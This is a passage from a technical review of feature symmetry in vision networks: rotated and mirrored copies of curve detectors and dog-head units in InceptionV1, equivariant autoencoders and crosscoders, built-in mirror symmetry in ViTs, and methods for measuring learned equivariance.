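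The same vectors also show each feature's symmetry. The blocks for 0° and 180° are equal in the line's row, while the blocks in a curve's row all differ from one another.

$S_{ij}$ is also 1 for two exact duplicates, since $g$ can be the identity. To merge units, one would therefore need to know which $g$ gave the maximum, because duplicates can be merged but rotated copies can't. The crosscoder still has a separate entry for each orientation, so it doesn't shorten the dictionary, but it adds a measure for grouping the entries afterwards.

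### The families in mixed3b

Gorton computed $S_{ij}$ for the features of mixed3b and plotted the result with UMAP, which places similar items close together in a few dimensions. The plot shows distinct clusters that largely match the families Olah's team had put together by hand. Some clusters are ordered internally, such as "divots and corners", which runs from more angular to more curved shapes. The plot for an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer shows some structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the borders between families are much fuzzier.

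This is encouraging, but a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence about which features belong together. Gorton reduced the similarities to four dimensions and then to two, and UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are. Gorton gives no score for how well the clusters agree with the hand-made families, and chose the cluster names with those families in mind. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is also somewhat unfair, because the ordinary autoencoder's plot used the plain cosine, which isn't designed to place rotated copies close together. The comparison shows that the new measure makes a difference, but some of that difference follows from how the measure is defined.

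The result on symmetry is easier to trust because the expected answer follows from geometry. Gorton compared the blocks within the vectors of three features of decreasing curvature. The curve detectors matched themselves only after a full 360-degree rotation, while the line feature matched itself after 180 degrees. The crosscoder's training did not specify which features were lines. However, the comparison covers only three features, and all the results come from one layer of one network.

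They also depend on the group, which the researcher has to choose. Two copies whose angles differ by something other than a multiple of 22.5 degrees can remain up to 11.25 degrees misaligned after the best reordering, so $S_{ij}$ can fall below 1 even for perfect copies. A triangle, for example, repeats every 120 degrees, which is not a multiple of 22.5. This crosscoder also can't match hue variants or copies at different scales, although Gorton suggests adding both kinds of transformation.

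### Autoencoders with built-in equivariance

Each transformation in the group adds another block to every dictionary vector, so a group crosscoder grows with its group. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by describing the effect of a rotation once for the whole layer. They assume that turning the image has nearly the same effect on the activations as multiplying them by a fixed matrix $M$:

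$$\psi(g^p x)\approx M^p\,\psi(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\psi(x)$ is the layer's activations, $g$ is one step of rotation and $p$ is the number of steps. For mixed3b, $M$ would have 480 × 480 = 230,400 entries regardless of the number of rotations. A second matrix handles reflections.

Erdogan and Lucic train the matrix separately from the autoencoder. They train the autoencoder to give the same feature strengths for every rotated version of an image and to reconstruct the activations for the unrotated image. Multiplying this reconstruction by $M^p$ then gives a reconstruction for the rotated image. One feature can therefore represent a shape in all its orientations.

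The assumption held very well for a small convolutional network trained on drawn shapes. For quarter turns, the matrix accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations on rotated images, compared with 18% for a prediction of no change. For a model trained on blood cells, the figures were 88% and 78%, so the matrix accounted for only about half of the change caused by the rotation.

Erdogan and Lucic tested whether the features were useful by training simple classifiers on them. The tasks included recognising shapes in particular positions and orientations, four types of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell. Classifiers based on the equivariant autoencoders were more accurate than those based on ordinary autoencoders or group crosscoders. But the equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed the activations less well than ordinary ones on the galaxies, the blood cells and a vision transformer,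 so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features. Some of the advantage was to be expected, because neither the galaxy and cell types nor the features depend on orientation.

Applying this method to the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which Erdogan and Lucic did not do, would be difficult because the method needs an upright version of each image as the reference. An upright photograph of a bowl and an upside-down photograph of an arch both contain a downward curve, and the activations at that position can be almost the same. The autoencoder should leave the activations for the bowl alone and turn those for the arch the right way up, which it can do only if the activations also indicate which way up the photograph is. The encoder doesn't output the angle, so the user has to supply $p$.

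### Angles and positions in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a second family, which responds to position, in the vision transformer whose curve detectors cover every angle. In the early layers, each member is active in one row, one column or one patch of the image, mostly regardless of what the image shows. Together, the members cover the whole grid of patches. In deeper layers, the areas they respond to become more diffuse.

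A transformer, like a convolutional layer, applies the same weights at every position, but it also adds a code for each patch's position to the input, which the position features detect. Sharing weights between patches also doesn't remove every shifted copy. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the patch grid and misses them when they fall across several patches, so detecting corners wherever they occur would take further features.

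The study traced how features build on one another by estimating how much each affects later ones. In the circuit for an upper-half curve, colour-contrast features feed a line detector, which feeds a simpler curve detector, which feeds the final one. In the position circuit it examined, two narrow position features combine into a broader one, which helps a later feature respond to the left side of objects.

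In tests on 1,500 ImageNet photographs, circuits made of autoencoder features accounted for 94% of this transformer's classification behaviour, averaged over circuit sizes, compared with 61% for circuits made of single units. This supports using features instead of units, at least in transformers. But the study traced only one curve detector's circuit, so it doesn't show whether the same wiring recurs in detectors for other angles.

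### One curve family with an angle

All these methods assume that a family has a definite number of members. That is reasonable for left-facing and right-facing snouts but less so for curves, which can point in any direction. Fel and colleagues describe the curve detectors as samples of one continuous variable, orientation. If they are right, the number of copies is partly a matter of choice. The continuous set of activations that orientation produces is called a manifold, and it forms a closed loop.

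Some geometry shows why an autoencoder would cut up a loop. Suppose the loop is a perfect circle, the dictionary has $n$ directions evenly spaced around it, and only one may be active at a time. The worst case is a point halfway between two directions, $180°/n$ from each. The share of its squared length that the reconstruction misses is

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{n}\right)$$

The reconstruction error is 50% with four directions, about 10% with ten and under 2% with 24. Each extra direction improves the reconstruction slightly, so the number of "curve detectors" depends on the size of the dictionary.

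Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this happen when they trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The total loss kept falling slowly as they added features, and levelled off only after dozens. They worry that a large autoencoder might use most of its dictionary on a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million different features, because a single manifold took up nearly all the rest.

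The best argument against this worry comes from their own experiments. When they let the points vary in strength as well as angle, which they consider more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension. For a circle in a plane, that means four features, one each for right, left, up and down. Two of these active together can reproduce any point at any strength.

It isn't clear which case applies to InceptionV1. The curve features from ordinary autoencoders each respond to a narrow range of angles, which looks like the first case. Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction of them pointed in almost the same direction as another feature. But those could be duplicates that the autoencoder created. This kind of training does little to prevent duplicates, because splitting one feature into two identical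 ones at half strength changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A count of similar features can therefore include these duplicates.

Fel, Kowal and Byun designed their block-sparse method, described in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, to keep a loop in one piece. It limits the number of active blocks but lets all the directions within an active block vary freely. The length of the block's output gives the strength of the feature, and its position gives the angle. They tested the method on artificial data made by adding known shapes, including circles, spheres and single directions. The blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, while an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%. The blocks did better even when the autoencoder was allowed to use its best set of directions, with as many directions as a block. The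 artificial data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the method was likely to succeed on it.

A control experiment tested whether the waves repeating two and three times per turn in the real curve loop were just noise. The trained block was given a signal with a single wave per turn plus random noise of matching size. Each of the higher waves then accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, over 300 times less than with the real curves. This rules out noise as the source of the higher waves, but it doesn't rule out the older description in terms of separate detectors.

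A better reason to prefer the continuous description is that it can be shorter. In a dictionary of 4,096 blocks with three directions each, identifying eight active blocks takes about 81 bits. If the same 12,288 directions were separate features, identifying 24 active ones would take about 247 bits. Fel and colleagues measured the full description length, including the strengths and the remaining error, on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer. With their main version of the method, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. They did not repeat this calculation for InceptionV1.

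If the loop is real, the ten units, the 16 rotations in Gorton's group and the several dozen features that a large autoencoder might learn are all samples of it at different spacings. Replacing any one of these sets with a single description, the curve family plus an angle, would look like a tenfold, sixteenfold or even larger simplification depending on the set, although the network is the same.

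## How does the repetition appear in the weights, and can one template replace it?

Grouping the ten curve detectors into one family that varies by angle describes what they respond to, but explaining how the network computes those responses requires examining the weights, which far outnumber the units. If one detector is a rotated copy of another, its incoming kernels should be rotated copies too. In InceptionV1 they often are, at least roughly, so a researcher who understands one circuit can predict the others.

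### The symmetry in words and symbols

The rule that Olah and colleagues give for the weights appeared earlier as a design requirement:

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

Here $a$ is a unit in one layer, $b$ is a unit in the next, and $T$ is a transformation, such as a quarter turn, that takes each unit to its copy. The weight between the two copies is the same as the weight between $a$ and $b$, so it depends only on the relation between the two units. Ordinary convolution is the special case in which $T$ is a shift.

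A kernel contains one weight for each offset between an earlier and a later position, and turning a picture turns the offsets too. For kernels the rule therefore becomes

$$K_{T(a)\to T(b)}=T\,K_{a\to b}$$

where the $T$ on the right turns the grid of weights. If $T$ is a change of hue, the grid stays as it is, because recolouring a picture moves nothing.

Some units are invariant, meaning that their response stays the same when the picture turns, so $T(a)=a$. A detector for fine texture may be one example. A family of units is equivariant if its members change places when the picture turns. Olah and colleagues sort circuits by which of the two layers contains an equivariant family.

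| Form of circuit | What turns | Rule for the kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | Later units only | $K_{a\to T(b)}=T\,K_{a\to b}$ |
| Equivariant to invariant | Earlier units only | $K_{T(a)\to b}=T\,K_{a\to b}$ |
| Equivariant to equivariant | Both | $K_{T(a)\to T(b)}=T\,K_{a\to b}$ |

### How a network creates orientation

The high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth content on the other. To build fifteen of them facing in different directions, the network could plausibly either combine parts that already have a direction or take parts without one and arrange them differently for each detector.

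*High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines the weights and shows that most of the conv2d2 units feeding detector 110 of mixed3a fall into two clusters. One cluster excites the detector from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two clusters feed the other detectors in the family, with the kernels rotated to match each detector's orientation.

To check that the clusters were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler patterns multiplied together. With $c$ for a unit in conv2d2 and $k$ for a detector, the approximation has the form

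$$K_{c\to k}\approx h_c\,H_k+l_c\,L_k$$

The non-negative numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ give unit $c$'s share in each of two factors. $H_k$ and $L_k$ are grids that show where detector $k$ uses those factors. Images optimised for one factor showed generic fine texture, and those optimised for the other showed generic smooth texture. On drawn patterns, the factors responded to frequency but mostly not to orientation.

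The grids $H_k$ and $L_k$ are nearly opposite, with one exciting where the other inhibits. Both rotate from one detector to the next. A reader can replace most of what the 192 × 15 = 2,880 kernels between conv2d2 and the family contain with two lists of units, one grid, and fifteen angles.

The architecture might partly explain why the factorisation found such a tidy structure. InceptionV1 passes these connections through a 1×1 convolution with few channels, which already forces the kernels to share a small number of patterns. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, some of which lack this bottleneck.

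Unit 181 of conv2d2 is harder to fit into the simple description because it already detects a contrast between textures, and so has a direction of its own. If detector 70 of mixed3a used that direction, the kernel between them should have a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the detector uses unit 181 much like any other source of fine texture. This happens to support the simple description, but we could not have known it without checking the kernel.

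### How a network removes orientation

Later layers often need to detect a feature regardless of its orientation. InceptionV1 combines several green-purple contrast units, which respond to green on one side and purple on the other, into a detector for a green spot surrounded by purple. Where each contrast unit should excite the spot detector depends on its orientation. At the right-hand edge of the spot, green lies to the left and purple to the right, so the contrast unit for this arrangement should excite the detector from the right. The unit for the opposite arrangement should excite it from the left, and the units with orientations in between should excite it from above and below.

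The kernels therefore rotate from one contrast unit to the next. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the transpose of the high-low frequency pattern. In a table of kernels with earlier units as rows and later units as columns, the high-low frequency pattern runs along a row and the contrast pattern runs down a column.

Sometimes a network builds units that depend on orientation, then immediately combines them into units that depend on it less. InceptionV1 combines a colour factor and a black-and-white factor into units with colour on one side only, then combines those into units with colour in the middle and none around it, or the reverse. The same inputs can also build different detectors. Early edge detectors form a small circle detector if each edge is at right angles to the line from the centre, and a detector for diverging lines if each edge lies along that line.

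The pattern that turns curve detectors into a circle detector recurs at larger scales in later layers. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives separate evidence for this kind of circuit in AlexNet. It describes removing weights while trying to preserve one unit's responses to chosen images. The unit appears to detect concentric circles. Its responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, but arcs at the same rotation and different scales shared one set. That network therefore has separate copies of the wiring for different rotations, but counting a separate copy for each scale would overstate the repetition.

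A circuit can also remove only part of a variation. Unit 345 of mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects, and high-low frequency detectors excite it along a vertical line, whichever side has the fine texture. The unit therefore keeps the angle of the boundary but does not distinguish a direction from its opposite. Similarly, the circuit for line detectors is equivariant for rotation and invariant for hue. Colour changes across the line excite the detectors for all hues, and colour changes along it inhibit them.

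### Sixteen kernels between four curves

When both layers contain a family, every member of one may connect to every member of the other. Hue is the simplest case because the weight grids don't rotate from one hue to the next. Olah and colleagues studied units that detect a coloured centre surrounded by the opposite colour. They found that each earlier unit excites the later unit for the same hue and tends to inhibit later units for slightly different hues. The weights between units for very different hues are close to zero. A single curve of weight against distance on the colour wheel can therefore summarise all the weights between the two families. Olah and colleagues chose these units because their circuit was straightforward, and some other units respond to a range of hues and have more complicated weights.

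In the curve circuit, the grids of weights also turn with the orientation of the curves. The curve detectors in mixed3b draw mainly on line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues picked four curve detectors from each layer, spaced at quarter turns, and the connections between the two sets form 16 kernels. Each mixed3b detector has positive weights along the shape of its own curve to the mixed3a detector for the same orientation, and negative weights along that shape to the mixed3a detector for the opposite orientation.

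U, L, D and R again stand for curves that bulge up, left, down and right, and $r$ rotates a grid a quarter turn anticlockwise. Four kernels connect the early U detector to the later detectors: $S$ to U (the same orientation), $Q$ to L, $O$ to D (the opposite orientation) and $P$ to R. The symmetry rule then gives the other twelve kernels.

| From the early detector | To later U | To later L | To later D | To later R |
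|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | $S$ | $Q$ | $O$ | $P$ |
| L | $rP$ | $rS$ | $rQ$ | $rO$ |
| D | $r^2O$ | $r^2P$ | $r^2S$ | $r^2Q$ |
| R | $r^3Q$ | $r^3O$ | $r^3P$ | $r^3S$ |

A small invented example shows the rule at work. Take 3×3 kernels instead of the real 5×5 ones, and let $Q$ and $P$ be zero:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad O=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&0&-1\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

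Suppose an arch in the picture activates the early U detector, with strength 1, at the top, left and right of the grid. The later U detector at the centre receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The later D detector receives −1 from the left and −1 from the right, and the ReLU turns the total of −2 into zero. So the four later detectors give 3, 0, 0 and 0. Now turn the picture anticlockwise by a quarter turn. The early L detector is active at the left, bottom and top, and the later L detector reads it through

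$$rS=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which again adds up to 3. The later R detector receives −2 through $rO$ and stays silent. The outputs are 0, 3, 0 and 0, the same numbers moved along by one place.

With 5×5 kernels, the full circuit has 16 × 25 = 400 weights, and the four kernels in the table's first row have 100. If the curve detectors were also perfectly mirror-symmetric, $P$ would be the mirror image of $Q$, and three kernels would be enough. The real circuit follows the scheme only approximately. Olah and colleagues chose these four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing.

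The scheme works less well for the whole family of ten. A square grid lines up with itself only after quarter turns. Rotating a 5×5 kernel by 36 degrees moves a weight two steps to the right of the centre to a point 1.6 steps across and 1.2 steps up, between grid points. A weight in the top right corner ends up 2.8 steps above the centre, outside the grid. A program can estimate the values at the grid points by interpolation, but even in an ideal family of ten, the kernels can't all be exact rotated copies of one another. The real family's orientations are also unevenly spaced, so its relative angles are not all multiples of 36 degrees.

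Relative angle still explains much of the detail in the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues note that when an early and a later detector differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better. A single template could include this effect if it took relative angle as an input, but not if it only distinguished "same" from "opposite".

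### Two pathways for dog heads

The copies can share a description without being interchangeable. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for recognising them. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for dog heads through four layers. Over three of these layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. Units that respond to heads facing either way then combine the two.

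The kernels in this circuit mirror each other. A unit for a head with a neck, for example, takes input from the head detector only on the side where the head should be, and its twin does so on the other side. The units that combine the two pathways accept left-facing and right-facing heads in areas that extend in opposite directions from the centre, so the snouts end up at the same point. If $\ell$ is the left-facing unit, $\ell'$ is its right-facing twin and $h$ is a unit that combines them, the ideal rule is

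$$K_{\ell'\to h}=m\,K_{\ell\to h}$$

where $m$ flips the grid from left to right. Someone who has understood the left-facing pathway can read the right-facing one off this rule.

Olah (2020) reports in the slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals that face right. The slides give no error rates, but the errors occurred where the account of the circuit predicts them, which wouldn't happen if the left- and right-facing detectors were duplicates.

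The network keeps the two sides apart, although it could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced this more careful solution. They also note that some parts of a head influence the later detectors directly, without passing through either pathway. The mirrored description covers the most striking part of the circuit, but these direct influences need a separate description.

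### Curve detectors written by hand

If a few templates capture how curve detection works, someone should be able to write a curve detector from the templates alone. The 2021 article *Curve Circuits* describes an attempt to do this. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one of its authors set the weights of an artificial network without looking at the original weights.

The design follows a chain that the team had found in InceptionV1. Gabor filters feed simple early line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the final curve detectors. Each stage follows much the same rule: a later unit has positive weights along the shape it detects, connecting it to earlier units whose orientation matches the tangent (the direction of the shape at that point). Each stage contains several rotated copies of roughly the same unit.

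Given the angles of two units, such a rule determines where on the grid the weights should be positive, and a program can apply it to every pair to fill in the weights. Olah describes a small Python program that did this for hundreds of units over five layers. According to Shah, the network written out in full has around 50,000 parameters, which the program describes more compactly.

The artificial units in *Curve Circuits* respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do. Their weights weren't copied from the natural units, so a wrong account of how lines build curves would probably have produced units that responded differently.

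The comparison has a gap, though, because drawn curves vary far less in texture than photographs do, even though they vary far more in shape. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that the natural units respond to curves largely regardless of brightness, colour and texture. Shah notes that the artificial units lacked this robustness to colour and texture. So the templates explain how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not how it does so in a photograph of a patterned cup. Tolerance for different textures may well need more weights, or weights with a less regular pattern.

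A simple template can leave out two other details. Some of the small curve detectors in conv2d2 prefer several nested curves at once, which Cammarata and colleagues believe helps later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. A template that followed a single thin arc would miss this preference. Curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the team calls combing. Combing may reflect wheel spokes and clock markings in the training pictures, help with detecting fur, or just be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. The team did not favour any of these explanations.

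In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second way to activate the curve detectors, but they also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. One could test how much these weights matter by replacing the natural units in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones and measuring how well it still classified photographs. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open problems, includes the questions of whether handwritten curve detectors can take in colour and how much performance they can recover.

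### Building the symmetry into a network

A designer can force a network's weights to be symmetrical instead of looking for symmetry after training. Olah and colleagues cite an early example that covered only the simplest features, a 2011 model subtitled "One Gabor to Rule Them All", which described images with shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of a single Gabor filter. Later designs extended the idea to hidden layers, often with a group convolution, which reuses a filter across a whole group of transformations as ordinary convolution reuses it across shifts.

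For quarter turns it works like this:

1. The first layer stores one kernel $\psi$ per feature. It turns the kernel to all four orientations and slides each version over the picture, which gives four maps $f_0$ to $f_3$.
2. A later layer stores four kernels for each pair of features, one for each relative angle. To compute orientation $g$ of the later feature, it turns these kernels by $g$ quarter turns, applies each to the matching earlier map and adds up the results:

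$$f'_g=\max\Big(0,\;b+\sum_{h=0}^{3}\big(r^{g}\psi_{h-g}\big)*f_h\Big)$$

3. Before the final scores, the network adds up or takes the largest of the four orientations, if the answer shouldn't depend on them.

The subscript $h-g$ wraps around, so −1 means 3, and all four orientations share the constant $b$. The second step stores only the four kernels needed for the table of curve kernels, and the layer produces all sixteen from them. During training, a correction to one stored kernel changes all its rotated copies, so they stay identical up to rotation.

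The first step shows why turning the picture only rearranges the maps. If one turns both a picture $x$ and a kernel, the resulting map turns with them. Turning the picture alone therefore gives

$$(r\,x)*(r^{g}\psi)=r\,\big(x*(r^{g-1}\psi)\big)$$

The map for orientation $g$ is now the old map for orientation $g-1$, rotated by a quarter turn. The ReLU doesn't affect this, because it acts on each value separately. Without this machinery, it is easy to make mistakes when deriving the weight sharing for several kinds of transformation at once. One member of Olah's team recalls many conversations in 2012 in which people made mistakes on whiteboards about combining shifts and rotations.

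For a whole layer and the mirror symmetry, Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, write the condition as

$$\tau(\psi)=P_1\,\psi\,P_0$$

Here $\psi$ contains all the kernels in the layer, $\tau$ flips each of them from left to right, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ swap mirrored twins among the input and output channels. Flipping all the kernels must have the same effect as swapping the twin channels. If no channel has a separate twin, every kernel must be symmetrical. If only the output channels come in pairs, the layer is invariant-to-equivariant.

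Bökman and Kahl also looked at ordinary networks that have no such constraint. They trained VGG11, a small VGG network, on CIFAR-10 and examined its 64 first-layer filters. When the training objective rewarded equal scores for a picture and its mirror image, nearly every filter was either symmetrical or had a mirrored twin. When flipped pictures were added to the training data without this reward, the twins matched less closely. Ordinary training can therefore come close to the condition even when the network's design doesn't impose it.

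Forcing the symmetry might still make a network worse at its task. Olah and colleagues' network with 16 forced rotations, described earlier, classified images very badly, but nobody had tuned it, so its poor performance is only weak evidence that the symmetry was the cause.

### Mirror symmetry at ordinary accuracy

*Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) gives better evidence on accuracy. The researchers built mirror symmetry into three modern kinds of network and trained them on ImageNet. Building in symmetry had often made networks slower for a given number of stored weights, because the network uses each weight several times. Bökman and colleagues avoid this slowdown by changing what the units represent.

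Suppose a layer has a left-facing unit with activation $u$ and a right-facing twin with activation $v$, and the next layer has another such pair. Without symmetry there are four weights between the pairs. With symmetry there are two different ones, $p$ between units that face the same way and $q$ between units that face opposite ways:

$$u'=p\,u+q\,v,\qquad v'=q\,u+p\,v$$

This saves storage but still takes four multiplications. Now take the sums and differences of the twins:

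$$u'+v'=(p+q)(u+v),\qquad u'-v'=(p-q)(u-v)$$

Two multiplications are enough if the network works with the sum and difference of the left-facing and right-facing values. Flipping the picture leaves the sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference, and neither feeds into the other. A network that stores sums and differences throughout needs about half the weights and half the arithmetic. It must briefly convert back to the left-facing and right-facing values to apply its activation function (a smoother relative of the ReLU), but this adds little computation.

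The table compares the ordinary versions with the mirror-equivariant ones. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, used here in a variant with the same resolution in every layer. ViT is the vision transformer.

| Network | Weights, ordinary (millions) | Weights, mirrored (millions) | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary | ImageNet accuracy, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 22.3 | 11.2 | 79.7% | 76.8% |
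| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1 | 43.6 | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 305.9 | 153.1 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 43.3 | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| ViT-L | 304.4 | 152.2 | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| ViT-H | 632.1 | 316.1 | 84.6% | 84.4% |

The largest networks lose little or nothing, and small ones lose up to three points. The mirrored version of one small transformer, ViT-S, failed to train. Each mirrored network has half the weights of its counterpart, so these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from the symmetry and how much from the smaller size. Bökman and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they took unchanged from the ordinary networks, restrain the small networks too strongly. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

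The best result, 85.0%, came from a hybrid of ViT-H with the symmetry in only the first half of its layers. Bökman and colleagues tried this because, they reasoned, early layers learn general features useful in every orientation, whereas later ones do more specialised work. It is also uncertain whether half the features should be sums and half differences, as in their design, because earlier work by Bökman and Kahl found that ordinary classifiers often learn more invariant features than equivariant ones.

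The new representation leaves fewer connections to study, because the weights between sums and differences are zero. But a unit that represents "left-facing minus right-facing" is harder to recognise than two mirrored snout detectors, so someone trying to understand the network would probably convert such units back into pairs before labelling them. Bökman and colleagues measured accuracy and speed but did not examine what the units detect.

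*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the eight rotations and reflections that map a square onto itself. A block of weights connecting eight copies to eight copies has 64 entries but at most eight distinct values, one for each relative transformation. The same change of representation as before reduces the 64 multiplications to 12. Over a complete ViT-H network, this reduces the arithmetic by about 40%, and accuracy on ImageNet matches the ordinary version. Some of the paper's networks, including the hybrid ViT-H, give up the symmetry in the later layers.

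These transformations all map the pixel grid onto itself, unlike the 36-degree steps between ten evenly spaced curve detectors, so exact symmetry is possible. Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) also use a discrete set of rotations and reflections in *REViT*, and report that their vision transformer classifies images better than earlier networks with this kind of built-in symmetry.

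## How exact are the copies, and why do they arise?

Ordinary training doesn't force two curve detectors to be rotated copies of each other, so researchers have to measure how closely they match. Most methods transform an image, run it through the network again, and check whether the activations change in a predictable way. A layer can pass some of these tests without containing any copies, so whether a pass is evidence of copies depends on the kind of predictable change being tested.

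### Fitting a map between activations

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a single rule that predicts a layer's activations on a transformed image from its activations on the original. With $\phi(x)$ for the activations on image $x$ and $g$ for a transformation such as a quarter turn, they fitted a matrix $A_g$ and a vector $b_g$ by minimising

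$$\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(A_g)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\phi(g x_i),\;A_g\,\phi(x_i)+b_g\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the prediction error, which the formula averages over $n$ images. The term $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the map simple, for instance by allowing only a few non-zero entries in each row. Some restriction is essential because a map of some kind exists for any layer whose activations contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Such a map could reconstruct the image, rotate it and run the network again.

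Lenc and Vedaldi also tested whether the predicted activations were accurate enough for AlexNet to classify images. They gave AlexNet a transformed image, used a fitted map to undo the transformation at one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet's normal error rate on ImageNet was 43%.

| Layer with the map | Error, vertical flip | Error, quarter turn | Channels invariant to horizontal flip | Channels invariant to quarter turn |
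|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | | |
| 1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| 4 | 48% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| 5 | 51% | 53% | 99.6% | 22% |

The early layers transform very predictably, even though AlexNet as a whole performs poorly on rotated images. The later layers transform less predictably, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to their more specialised features. Horizontal flips hardly need a map, because the error is only 44% without one. By the fifth layer, nearly every channel responds similarly to an image and its mirror image.

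These results don't show that the early layers contain rotated or flipped copies. Take a picture with two pixels, $x_1$ on the left and $x_2$ on the right, and a layer with two units:

$$a=x_1,\qquad b=x_1+x_2$$

Flipping the picture swaps the pixels, so the new activations are $a'=x_2=b-a$ and $b'=b$. A linear map predicts them perfectly, but no unit detects the right-hand pixel alone, so $a$ has no mirrored copy. If the layer consisted of exact copies, the map would only reorder the units. It would need one old activation to predict each new one, or a few where the grids of positions don't line up. Lenc and Vedaldi's best sparse map for vertical flips in AlexNet used 25 activations to predict each new one.

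### Measuring tiny transformations

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting a map. They transform the image by a very small amount and measure how fast the equivariance breaks down. For rotation, with $R_t$ for a turn by angle $t$, the Lie derivative of a network or layer $f$ is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}R_{-t}\,f(R_t\,x)$$

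The formula turns the picture, applies $f$, and turns the resulting maps back. If $f$ is equivariant, the two turns cancel out and the derivative is zero. Class scores have no positions, so for a classifier's final output there is nothing to turn back. The local equivariance error averages the squared size of this derivative over images and divides by the number of output values $d$:

$$\mathrm{LEE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\lVert\mathcal{L}f(x)\rVert^2}{d}$$

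Gruver and colleagues also used the chain rule to estimate how much each layer contributes to the whole network's error. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from activation functions such as the ReLU. They attribute this to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail in a signal. For example, a wave with seven cycles, sampled at eight points, gives the same values as a wave with one cycle. If the seven-cycle wave shifts slightly to the right, the sampled wave appears to move left, as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards. The ReLU makes aliasing worse by adding sharp kinks to smooth signals.

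Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained classifiers. More accurate models had less equivariance error under small shifts, and convolutional networks did no better than transformers of the same accuracy, although convolution is supposed to guarantee shift equivariance. Smoothing the activations before downsampling helped a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training methods helped more. The models were also less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images, so some of what they learned was specific to the training data.

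None of this directly concerns families of copies. The Lie derivative, as Gruver and colleagues apply it to convolutional layers, rotates each unit's activation map but does not reorder the units. When an image rotates slightly, some activity in a perfect family of curve detectors shifts from one detector to the next, and the measure counts this shift as error. A layer of units that ignore orientation would score perfectly even if it contained no rotated copies.

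### Looking for the matching unit

A more direct test is to search for the copy. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, score unit $c$ by

$$E(c,g)=\max_{c'}\;\mathrm{corr}\big(f(gx)_c,\;g\,f(x)_{c'}\big)$$

They record the unit's map on the transformed image. They then apply the same transformation to each unit's map on the original image and find the unit $c'$ whose transformed map correlates best with the recorded one. They average this equivariance score over a layer's units and 2,000 images. A separate invariance score compares each unit only with itself. If the equivariance score is much higher than the invariance score, the best match is usually a different unit, as it would be in a family of copies.

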